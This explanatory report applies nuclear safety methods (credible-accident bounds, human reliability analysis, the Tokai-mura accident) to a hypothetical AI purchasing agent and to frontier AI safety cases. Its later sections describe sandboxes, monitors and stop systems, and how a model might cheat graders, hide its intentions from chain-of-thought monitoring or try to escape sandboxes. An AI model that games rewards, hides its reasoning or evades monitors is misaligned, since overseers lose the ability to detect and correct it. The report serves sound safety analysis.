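American regulators began choosing credible accidents because they had few real ones to study. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. According to a *Book Review* of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, AEC officials imagined the worst thing that might realistically happen to a reactor, then asked designers to prove that it would not harm the public.

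By around 1962, the "maximum credible accident" was central to American decisions about where to build reactors. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of the period, describes a sample calculation in the AEC's draft siting criteria. Analysts assumed a limiting accident and an amount of radioactive material in the core, worked out how the weather would spread it, and estimated the radiation's effects on people. The results determined the size of an area where nobody could live and a larger zone where few people could. The calculation assumed that the containment building would hold, so it did not show what would happen if the building failed.

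Not everyone wanted public safety to depend entirely on this choice. An early statement of siting aims in the NRC's files deals mainly with credible accidents, but its last aim is that even the most serious possible accident, "not normally considered credible", should not kill a catastrophic number of people. This aim requires analysts to consider accidents beyond the credible limit, even if designers do not have to protect against them fully. According to Mounfield, the nuclear industry commonly used the phrase "maximum credible accident" until the Chernobyl disaster, although its meaning varied somewhat between reactor types.

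In 1967, the British nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer challenged the practice of regulating by choosing particular accidents. He found it arbitrary, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. He objected that no logical line divides credible accidents from incredible ones. For example, if the limit is once in a million years, a designer must protect against an accident expected once in 900,000 years but can ignore one expected once in 1.1 million, even if the second would kill far more people.

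Farmer wanted analysts to consider "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences". He drew a curve showing the maximum tolerable frequency for each size of accident, measured by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope. Small releases could happen fairly often, but large ones had to be much rarer. An analyst would plot each possible accident on the graph, and if any fell above the curve, the reactor or its site would need to change.

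The purchasing company could draw a similar curve. Suppose it can tolerate a £10,000 loss once a year, and wants a larger loss of any given size to cost no more than £10,000 a year on average. It could then tolerate a loss of C pounds 10,000/C times a year, so a £200,000 loss would be tolerable once in 20 years. If large losses do disproportionate harm, the company might make the tolerable frequency fall with a higher power of C. With a power of 1.5 and the same starting point, it could tolerate the £200,000 loss only once in about 89 years. The company would need to estimate how often this loss might happen, but would not need to decide whether it was credible.

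A curve also needs a rule for combining accidents. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warns that people sometimes confuse a boundary curve, which shows only what is unacceptable, with a probability density function, which shows how probability is distributed across accidents of different sizes. If analysts compare each accident with the boundary separately, they could divide one accident into many slightly different versions until each falls below the line. A cumulative curve avoids this by showing the total probability of all accidents above a given size, however finely they are divided. Okrent (1975) also combined accidents, multiplying the size of each release by its probability and adding the results to get an overall release rate.

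Analysts can use Farmer's approach to estimate the risk to an individual. They cannot do this from a maximum credible accident alone, because it has a size but no stated frequency. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, made such an estimate by assuming that a reactor met Farmer's release limits, so the result was only as reliable as that assumption.

Defenders of the older, deterministic approach replied, with good reason, that nobody could estimate the frequencies well enough. Engineers calculated them with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through combinations of failures. As the American Nuclear Society explains, analysts had limited data and might miss some types of failure, so the overall probabilities could be badly wrong. They therefore used fault trees only to compare versions of a design. A deterministic analyst could choose a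 severe accident and test the plant's protection against it without knowing exactly how rare it was.

The dispute continued when the US government published a large probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that critics attacked the 1975 report so severely that the agency's commissioners disavowed its executive summary. A major reactor accident later revived interest in the report's methods. Neither approach has replaced the other. ONR now asks for deterministic analysis to show that a plant can withstand significant faults, and probabilistic analysis to estimate its overall risk.

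ONR has also adopted some of Farmer's reasoning in its cut-offs. A plant generally needs no special safety system against a type of fault expected less than once in 10 million years. If the resulting accident could kill 100 people or more, the limit is once in 100 million years. In each case, ONR sets the limit at a tenth of the total frequency it considers broadly acceptable, so that no single type of accident makes up too much of the risk. The limit is therefore lower for more harmful accidents, but somebody still has to estimate a very small frequency.

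### When the argument itself may be wrong

Nobody has a million years of plant records, so an estimate of once in a million years has to come from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is only the probability of an accident if the argument is sound. To get the actual probability, an analyst must also consider what happens if the argument is wrong:

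P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the accident and A is the statement "the argument is sound". P(X|A) is the probability of the accident if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the safety case. P(not A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the accident if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of an accident in a given year at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the chance of an accident that year is one in ten. The chance that the argument is right and an accident still happens is 0.000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a million. The chance that the argument is wrong and an accident happens is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The total is about 101 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument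 is wrong.

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), as the table shows by keeping the claim and the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw fixed.

| Chance of an accident if the argument is flawed | Actual chance of an accident | Increase over the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |

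A flaw therefore undermines the claim only if it would leave the accident fairly likely. In the third row, an event that seemed rare enough to be "not credible" would be slightly too likely to meet the NRC's limit for "highly unlikely".

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in medical journals would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors do not always lead to a retraction. These figures are only a rough guide, since scientific papers are not safety cases. A safety case also contains many separate arguments. If it excludes 100 failures and each exclusion has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is.

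Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he underestimated the age of the Earth, partly because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the relevant theory, but their model omitted the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because two pieces of software used different units. Pessimistic inputs would not necessarily have prevented any of these errors. Doubling every quantity in a model, for example, does not reveal a process that the model leaves out.

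Particle physics has a closer parallel to screening out an accident. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of an error in each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The collider had run for five years when other researchers noticed an actual flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, so its survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The corrected analysis found a risk below one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion.

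A claimed probability can be so small that it reveals little about the real risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than that, so making the number smaller would add no useful reassurance.

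Greater uncertainty can lower a moderate probability estimate as well as raise it, but if the claimed probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Every argument might be flawed, which leads to the objection that nobody could ever rule anything out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a related problem, "Pascal's mugging", in which even a tiny probability seems to justify banning an activity if someone claims that the harm would be large enough. Ord and colleagues respond with the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, and refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so. An analyst can therefore still exclude a failure that has no plausible mechanism, but should be cautious about claiming that a failure is extremely improbable if there is a plausible mechanism for it.

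Additional arguments can reduce the chance of error if they are independent. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider gave several reasons not to fear black holes. They should decay quickly. If they did not, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have revealed any danger. If both ideas were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars would still rule out rapid growth. Each argument covers a way in which the previous one could fail. If two fully independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice, arguments often share data or assumptions, so the benefit may be much smaller.

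### What the safety case should record

A reviewer can challenge a worst credible failure only if the safety case shows how the analyst chose it. The record should state what the bound covers, the reason for excluding anything worse, the supporting evidence, and the findings that would reopen the decision. If the company chooses £200,000 as its worst credible loss from the purchasing account, its record might look like this.

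| Part of the record | Example for the purchasing account |
|---|---|
| Scope | Payments from this account by this version of the agent, with a maximum balance of £200,000; excludes other harm, such as leaked passwords |
| Ground for excluding a larger loss | The bank refuses payments above the balance; the company treats this as a safety control and does not call a larger loss incredible |
| Evidence | The bank's written terms and a test payment above the balance, which the bank refused |
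| Findings that would reopen the decision | The bank offers an overdraft, someone raises the maximum balance, the agent gains access to another account, or a similar account is overdrawn elsewhere |

The maximum balance also belongs on the company's list of controls. The NRC allows a plant to exclude a hazard if the plant holds too little material to cause serious harm, but if the operator controls how much it holds, that limit becomes a safety control. The company would therefore need to prevent a finance manager from adding another £300,000 without a new safety review.

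Someone must also be responsible for noticing when the assumptions change. NRC expects operators to assess changes to equipment, procedures and control systems with the same methods as the original analysis and with similarly qualified people. Changes in how people work can be harder to spot and may not trigger a new analysis, so ONR asks for generous margins where an estimate depends on human activity. For example, if the company's staff gradually start approving orders in bulk, no technical change will alert the safety team.

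The company cannot yet complete the same record for a worst credible loss of £10,000, because it has no acceptable ground for ruling out a £20,000 order. It could create that ground by asking the bank to refuse any payment above £10,000, but it would also need to limit the number of payments, since 20 orders of £10,000 would still empty the account.

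## How badly can human procedures fail?

The purchasing company's £10,000 figure comes from one kind of accident, typing an extra zero. People also depart from procedures in other ways, some of which can cost far more.

### Slips, mistakes, shortcuts and violations

ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors, distinguishes errors from violations. An error is an unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard. A violation is a deliberate but non-malicious departure from a rule, so fraud and sabotage need a separate analysis.

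Safety specialists commonly divide errors into slips, in which a person intends the right action but does the wrong one, and mistakes, in which a person does what they intended but the intention was wrong. They divide violations into routine shortcuts, which have become the normal way of doing the job, and one-off decisions to set a rule aside.

| Departure | Example at the purchasing company | What determines the size of the loss |
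|---|---|---|
| Slip | Someone types £10,000 instead of £1,000 | The extra digit |
| Mistake | An approver thinks a daily charge of £20,000 is the price for a year | What the approver wrongly believes |
| Routine shortcut | Staff approve the whole queue unread every Friday | Whatever is in the queue |
| One-off violation | A manager suspends the limit to meet a deadline | What the manager needs to finish the job |

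A bound of £10,000 covers the slip in the table but doesn't apply to the last two rows. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose stops when the work is done, which may be well past the limit. The breach can also last longer, because someone who mistypes a number may notice and correct it, but someone taking a shortcut sees nothing to correct. Colleagues often take the same shortcut, so a second approver may skip the same check.

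British employers' risk assessments must cover people acting outside their training and procedures. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) notes that recent court judgments require employers to think deliberately about risks that are not obvious, including this one.

### How analysts estimate human error

Human reliability analysis is the study of how people could fail at a task and how likely they are to do so. It covers errors made before a fault starts, as it starts and afterwards. At the purchasing company, someone might set a fraud alert at the wrong level months earlier, approve a bad order, or fail to call the bank afterwards.

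Analysts first divide the task into steps. For each step, they list the possible errors and violations, and how anyone would notice them. They then consider what makes the task easier or harder, such as training, workload, screen layout and the time available. ONR expects them to do this before any calculation.

The analyst then gives each action a human error probability, the chance that a person gets it wrong on one attempt. One well-known source of these probabilities is the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), by Swain and Guttmann. A 1980 draft, published by the NRC, gives a general figure of 3 in 1,000 for omitting a step or doing it wrongly. If the company started from that figure and tripled it because its approvers are in a hurry, it would get 9 in 1,000, or about 1 in 100.

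Such an estimate is only as good as the match between the original task and the new one. ONR expects operators to justify the comparison when they take a probability from a database. It also warns against relying on incident records alone, because staff may not report every failure.

The company could measure how often its staff miss bad orders by slipping fake ones into the queue. If staff rejected all 100 fake orders, the company could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 3%, because staff with a 3% miss rate would still catch all 100 about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that staff miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 fake orders without a single miss. The result would also apply only to conditions like those of the test, and staff who expected a test might read more carefully.

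### Why a second check adds less than it seems

Suppose two approvers each miss 1 bad order in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same order 1 time in 10,000. But if the first approver misses an order because the screen is confusing, the second is more likely to miss it too.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook sets out a method for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how closely related the tasks are and how soon one follows the other. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second action fails after the first has failed. Below, k is the chance that the second action would fail if it were independent of the first, and the last two columns assume both approvers have an error rate of 1 in 100.

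| Dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first | Result when k = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6.0% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15.1% | About 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | About 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the second approver catches only about half of what the first one misses. Training that cut the second approver's own error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower the chance that both fail only from 1 in 198 to 1 in 200. The same improvement in the first approver would lower it to about 1 in 2,000. The company would gain more by removing whatever links the two errors.

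An example in the NRC draft shows how one error can cause several later ones. A technician adjusts three safety instruments with the same test equipment. If he got each one wrong independently 1 time in 100, he would get all three wrong once in a million. But the example assumes that 1 time in 100 he also sets up the test equipment wrongly, which makes every instrument seem to need adjusting. With the draft's illustrative figures for how often he would become suspicious, he would get all three wrong about 1 time in 2,000, or 500 times as often as if the errors were independent.

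The formulas look more precise than the evidence behind them. The draft describes their values as interim, chosen partly because the alternatives produced joint probabilities that seemed implausible. With evenly spaced levels, for example, even low dependence raised the joint probability too much. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

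Yang and Park tested THERP's dependence values on data from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They used students because professional operators made too few errors on the simulator for the data to be useful. For pairs of actions, the researchers counted how often a student who failed at the first also failed at the second. They calculated the degree of dependence on a scale where THERP's "low" is 5%, "moderate" about 14% and "high" 50%. Their eight example pairs ranged from 20% to 100%, and five were at about 50% or more.

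These results are preliminary because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials. In every pair at least one student failed at both actions, so the examples may overstate how dependent ordinary tasks are. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display. If that holds elsewhere, the company might do better to show its second approver the supplier's invoice instead of the same screen.

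In a newer method that the NRC published in 2021, analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation for the next action. ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) advises operators not to claim several "independent" procedural controls to reach an unrealistically high level of protection.

### Why claims about people have a floor

Even after allowing for dependence, an analyst can calculate a very small failure probability by adding more checks. Three approvers with independent error rates of 1 in 100 would all miss the same order once in a million. To limit such claims, analysts use a human performance limiting value, the lowest failure probability they will accept for all the human actions in one sequence of events combined. If the company set this value at 1 in 100,000, it would have to use that figure for its three approvers, and a fourth would not lower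 it.

ONR gives two reasons for such a limit. Heavy workload or a poor safety culture can weaken every check at once, even if the checks aren't directly connected. The analyst may also have missed some kinds of error, and when the calculated probability is very low, these could account for most of the real risk, as Ord and colleagues warned.

ONR does not prescribe a single floor, but it examines claims below 1 in 100,000 more closely and considers whether the operator could have used an engineered control instead. Operators must analyse the direct links between actions before applying a limiting value, so they cannot use that value to avoid studying the task.

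An operator could try to avoid these estimates by assuming that people always fail and showing that the overall risk is still acceptable. ONR is wary of this too. The argument works only if the analyst has found every important error and dependence, and managers might use it to excuse badly designed tasks. Even if the analyst sets the probability of breaching a procedural limit to 1, they still need to estimate how far people will exceed it.

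### Seven batches at Tokai-mura

The 1999 accident at Tokai-mura shows how far past a limit people can go. Workers at a plant owned by the company JCO were preparing uranium fuel for an experimental reactor. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, the approved procedure was to dissolve uranium powder in a dissolution tank, mix the solution in a storage column, and then move it to a precipitation tank. The plant relied on the design of this process and on mass and volume limits to prevent a chain reaction.

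JCO had already changed the process twice, according to CEA, France's atomic energy commission. One of these changes, in 1996, let workers dissolve impure uranium in buckets. The company's own safety group approved both changes and listed them in the quality assurance manual. In a further change, workers mixed the solution in the precipitation tank instead of the narrow columns, because the tank's mechanical stirrer made the job easier. The columns were the right shape to prevent a chain reaction. The tank was wider, so its safety depended on a limit of 2.4 kg of uranium, or one batch.

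Workers poured four batches into the tank on 29 September and three more the next day, according to a Japanese archive of accidents, the Failure Knowledge Database. The total was about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. At about 10:35 on 30 September the solution went critical. Three workers received large doses of radiation, and two of them later died.

*Summary of the JCO Criticality Accident in Tokai-mura and a Dose Assessment* (Tanaka, 2001) reports that the solution was 18.8% enriched, so 16.6 kg of uranium contained about 3.1 kg of uranium-235, roughly four times the 784 g minimum critical mass for pure uranium-235. Even two batches would have contained about 900 g. The tank still stayed subcritical overnight with four batches in it, because conditions inside were less favourable to a chain reaction than those assumed in calculating that minimum. The first day's breach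 therefore gave the workers no warning that another three batches would be dangerous.

The chain reaction continued for about 19 hours. The authorities told about 310,000 people to stay indoors and evacuated residents within 350 metres, according to the NRC. NRC staff agreed with Japanese investigators that the general causes were inadequate regulatory oversight, a poor safety culture and inadequate training. Limiting values are meant to allow for shared weaknesses like these, which can affect every person in the process at once.

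Before the accident, JCO and the officials who licensed the plant did not consider a criticality accident credible. An analyst who assumed that workers might make one slip would probably have considered a double batch, but the workers loaded seven. They were using the tank to mix several batches together, so the size of the breach depended on how much they wanted to mix, not on how often they lost count. Seven batches of 6.5 litres came to about 45 litres, which the tank could hold.

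### Uranium in the scrubber at Columbia

The limit at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, failed more slowly. In 2016, Westinghouse reported that about 87 kg of uranium had collected in a scrubber, a device that washes particles and fumes out of exhaust air. The limit was 29 kg. There was no chain reaction. Westinghouse had assumed in its safety analysis that only small amounts of uranium would collect there, so it had not treated a build-up this large as credible.

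The 87 kg of uranium in the scrubber built up gradually, and the amount depended on how fast it collected and how long it stayed there. Suppose a scrubber collects 1 kg a week and workers clean it every 20 weeks, so they normally find 20 kg, which is below a 29 kg limit. If each cleaning left half the deposit behind, the amount just before cleaning would rise towards 40 kg, even though workers had recorded every cleaning in the maintenance log. If they stopped cleaning altogether, the deposit would reach 87 kg in 87 weeks.

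A double-batch assumption doesn't help much here because there are no batches. The analyst has to ask how long the build-up could go unnoticed, and whether staff measure the uranium or only assume that cleaning removes it. ONR warns inspectors that fissile mass can be difficult to measure accurately, so a measurement needs its own margin for error. The purchasing company faces a similar risk from subscriptions that renew daily. A £900 daily charge stays under the £1,000 limit, but it adds up to £81,000 if nobody reviews it for 90 days.

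### When people supervise AI

People who supervise an AI system have to notice when it is wrong, and automation bias can make that harder. This is the tendency to rely on an automated result instead of looking for independent evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence from medicine, aviation and defence and describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice despite evidence against it. An approver at the purchasing company would make an error of omission if they approved a fraudulent order because it carried no warning, and an error of commission if they accepted the label "low risk" on an order that was obviously too large.

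In a randomised study that Stein describes, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points with accurate AI advice and fell by 11.3 points with systematically biased advice. When the biased advice came with explanations of the AI's reasoning, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In a separate study, junior doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers deliberately made the system's output wrong.

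Good advice can still improve people's accuracy on average. In a randomised trial of chest-pain cases, help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. But a safety case mostly has to address what happens when the AI is wrong. If the effects in the 13-state study carried over to a system that gave bad advice in one case out of ten, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, even though people would do much worse in the cases where the system needed supervision.

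These studies measured how people use advice, not how they approve an agent's actions, so the percentages do not apply directly to the purchasing company. But evidence from other fields suggests that the problem is general. In flight simulators, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not. The company should therefore be sceptical if its staff say they would never approve a £200,000 order.

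Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling many similar requests, nearly all of them harmless. It can end in rubber-stamping, where people approve everything without checking. Stein argues that reliable systems make this more likely, because people learn from experience that checking is usually unnecessary. He acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear reviews is still limited, so his claim is partly a prediction based on other kinds of work.

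The approval record may not show that staff are approving requests without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a person who approves every request unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches the bad request but wrongly rejects two good ones out of 1,000 is right 99.8% of the time. The company needs to know what share of bad requests its staff catch, which is 0% for the first person and 100% for the second.

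Adding reviewers does not reliably help. In one experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but telling them to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. Training with deliberate automation failures also helped but did not remove the bias. ONR expects a sign-off to make clear what the person is checking and how. For example, the company could ask approvers to enter the price from the supplier's invoice before the screen shows the agent's figure. This would stop them from approving an order with a single click, although they could still copy the wrong number.

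### What limits the size of a breach

These methods can sometimes give a useful estimate of how often a procedure fails. The estimate is most credible for a routine task that people repeat under similar conditions, where someone has tested how often they miss a problem. It is much less credible for a rare decision made under pressure, or for a shortcut recorded as compliance.

None of these estimates limits how large a failure can be. If staff miss 1 bad order in 100, the same rate applies to an order for £2,000 and one for £200,000. Staff might notice the larger order more easily, but the company would need evidence of that, and people who approve orders unread would not notice it. The bank balance limits the loss. At Tokai-mura, the physical limits were the size of the tank and the amount of solution available. At Columbia, they were the amount of uranium that could reach the scrubber and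 the space for it to collect. In an AI test, if someone wrongly confirms that the internet is disconnected, the limit is whatever the agent can reach through the connection.

The company can use its error rates to decide whether it needs another approver, but not to justify £10,000 as its worst credible loss.

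## What failures do safety cases for AI assume today?

Safety cases for AI usually begin with the model rather than the people around it. They assume that a model could help someone make a weapon, break into computer systems or act against its instructions, then argue that tests or safeguards make this unlikely enough. Staff appear mostly as part of the safeguards, because they run the tests, answer the alerts and approve the next step. The purchasing company's safety case would be of this kind if it examined how the agent might overspend but assumed that someone reads each approval request.

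### The designs of 2024

Much of the later work builds on two papers from 2024. According to a literature review by Feakins and colleagues, one of these papers, by Clymer and colleagues, is concerned with catastrophes that cost billions of dollars or kill thousands of people. The safety case in Clymer and colleagues' paper applies to a "deployment window", a set period of use, and the developer tests the model before that period begins.

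Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer show that its system poses no unacceptable risk. Such risks can include helping someone create a weapon, but the proposal does not choose one failure in advance. They use "developer" to mean the company that builds the underlying model, so their proposal would not cover the purchasing company if it had built its agent on another company's model.

Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute then wrote a template for a "cyber inability argument", which Clymer and colleagues had outlined. The assumed failure is a new kind of cyberattack, and the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to carry one out. If that is true, the model could not make the attack even if staff ignored every rule about access to it.

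An inability argument still depends on procedures, because people have to run the tests correctly. If they test an older version of the model by mistake, or forget to give it tools that an attacker would have, they may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The developer may then have no other safeguard, having decided that it did not need one.

Other safety cases, including the institute's sketch of an "AI control safety case", assume that the model may be hostile and argue that the safeguards would still work.

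### OpenAI's rules for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 after a series of incidents with its agents, calls for safety cases for training as well as for release. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results it scores highly. OpenAI believes developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". New behaviour can emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

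The guidelines assume a failure in which a model learns to misbehave during training and then does so before the run ends. They do not cover using models inside the company or releasing them to customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The technical safeguards begin with people and software checking the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. Engineers strengthen the sandbox and the computers that host it, using partly trained models to search for gaps. They log the agents' actions to storage that nobody can alter. A monitoring system looks for misbehaviour and sends priority alerts to a person on call.

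*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the operational safeguards in more detail. Once the safety case is complete, another member of staff looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, staff must start pausing all affected runs.

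OpenAI's division between technical and operational safeguards differs from the division between engineered and procedural controls, because some of the safeguards OpenAI calls technical still need a person to act.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's category | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training tasks | Technical | People and software find the flawed tasks |
| Sandbox | Technical | Nobody has to act during the run, but engineers must have configured it correctly |
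| Unalterable records | Technical | The storage system refuses changes |
| Priority alerts | Technical | A person responds, or software pauses the run |
| Dissent report | Operational | A colleague finds the weakness and the training team deals with it |
| Senior veto | Operational | A leader recognises the danger and stops the run |
| Pause after a new discovery | Operational | Someone realises that the discovery undermines the case |

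The dissent report should catch some weak arguments, but its writer starts from a finished case, so they may overlook a failure that the case never mentions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi says the guidelines also include a heading on the completeness of the remaining risks, and he worries about relying on a list of those risks. He also thinks OpenAI should record an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. ONR's advice to count every attempted entry to a radiation room supports this view. A record of successful escapes alone would not show how often the sandbox is needed.

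### What happens when nobody answers an alert

The guidelines do allow for one lapse by staff. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, according to 卜. This engineered control backs up the procedural one if the person on call is asleep or dealing with another problem.

This protects against an alert that nobody answers, but not necessarily against someone who acknowledges the alert, wrongly decides that it is harmless and lets the run continue. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer acknowledged an alert in September 2026, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A pause triggered only by a missing acknowledgement would not have stopped that run.

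OpenAI's earlier rule depended even more on people. In August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern was a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if everyone met their deadlines.

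With the same timings, if the purchasing company's agent placed a £1,000 order every minute, the company could lose £60,000 before anyone broke a rule. If staff left the agent running for two and a half hours, the loss would be £150,000. A safety case based on the nominal limit would use the £60,000 figure. To use the worst credible breach, the company would have to decide how long staff might credibly leave the agent running. The £200,000 balance would run out after three hours and 20 minutes.

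OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a job once someone decides to. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company introduced in November. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. If a person or monitoring system orders a job to stop, its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

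OpenAI also requires every research job that uses an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. The link can show that someone approved the case, but not that they read it carefully. Control Room shortens the delay after a decision to stop, but not the time people take to reach that decision.

### Allowing for one layer to fail

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers research, internal use and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company uses several layers of protection, including sandboxing, monitoring and alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend). OpenAI expects that if one layer fails, the others will prevent harm, limit it or alert someone.

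OpenAI relies on different layers of protection at different stages. During research, it does not yet fully trust the model's alignment, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxing. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape these barriers.

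This assumption is more demanding than a single perfect safeguard, but weaker than double contingency unless the layers are independent. Monitoring works better when a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, includes its intentions. A badly aligned model might leave them out, so a failure of alignment could also make monitoring less reliable.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries something harmful in one task in 1,000, and monitoring misses one harmful action in 100. If these failures are independent, a harmful action goes undetected once in 100,000 tasks. If the model hides its reasoning whenever it misbehaves, and monitoring then misses half of its harmful actions, one goes undetected once in 2,000 tasks. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how the two failures are related.

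The model's reach also grows once staff begin using it for ordinary work. They can then give it access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk, and says it relies more on alignment, live monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The purchasing company would be doing the same if it raised the account balance once the agent had passed its tests. The tests might make a large loss less likely, but the higher balance would increase the largest possible loss.

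### Frameworks based on capability thresholds

Before these guidelines, developers' main safety documents were frameworks that tied safeguards to what a model could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

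The assumed failure is the serious harm that a model at each threshold could cause. The framework relies on people to recognise that a model has crossed a threshold and to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Both are procedural controls, and if people miss a crossed threshold, they may never assess the safeguards.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar arrangements in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk decisions went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an alert threshold triggered a response plan, which internal bodies such as its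 AGI Safety Council would review and approve.

Both companies combined an assumption about a dangerous model with approval by senior people. Anthropic has since replaced its policy with version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026 and uses regular risk reports.

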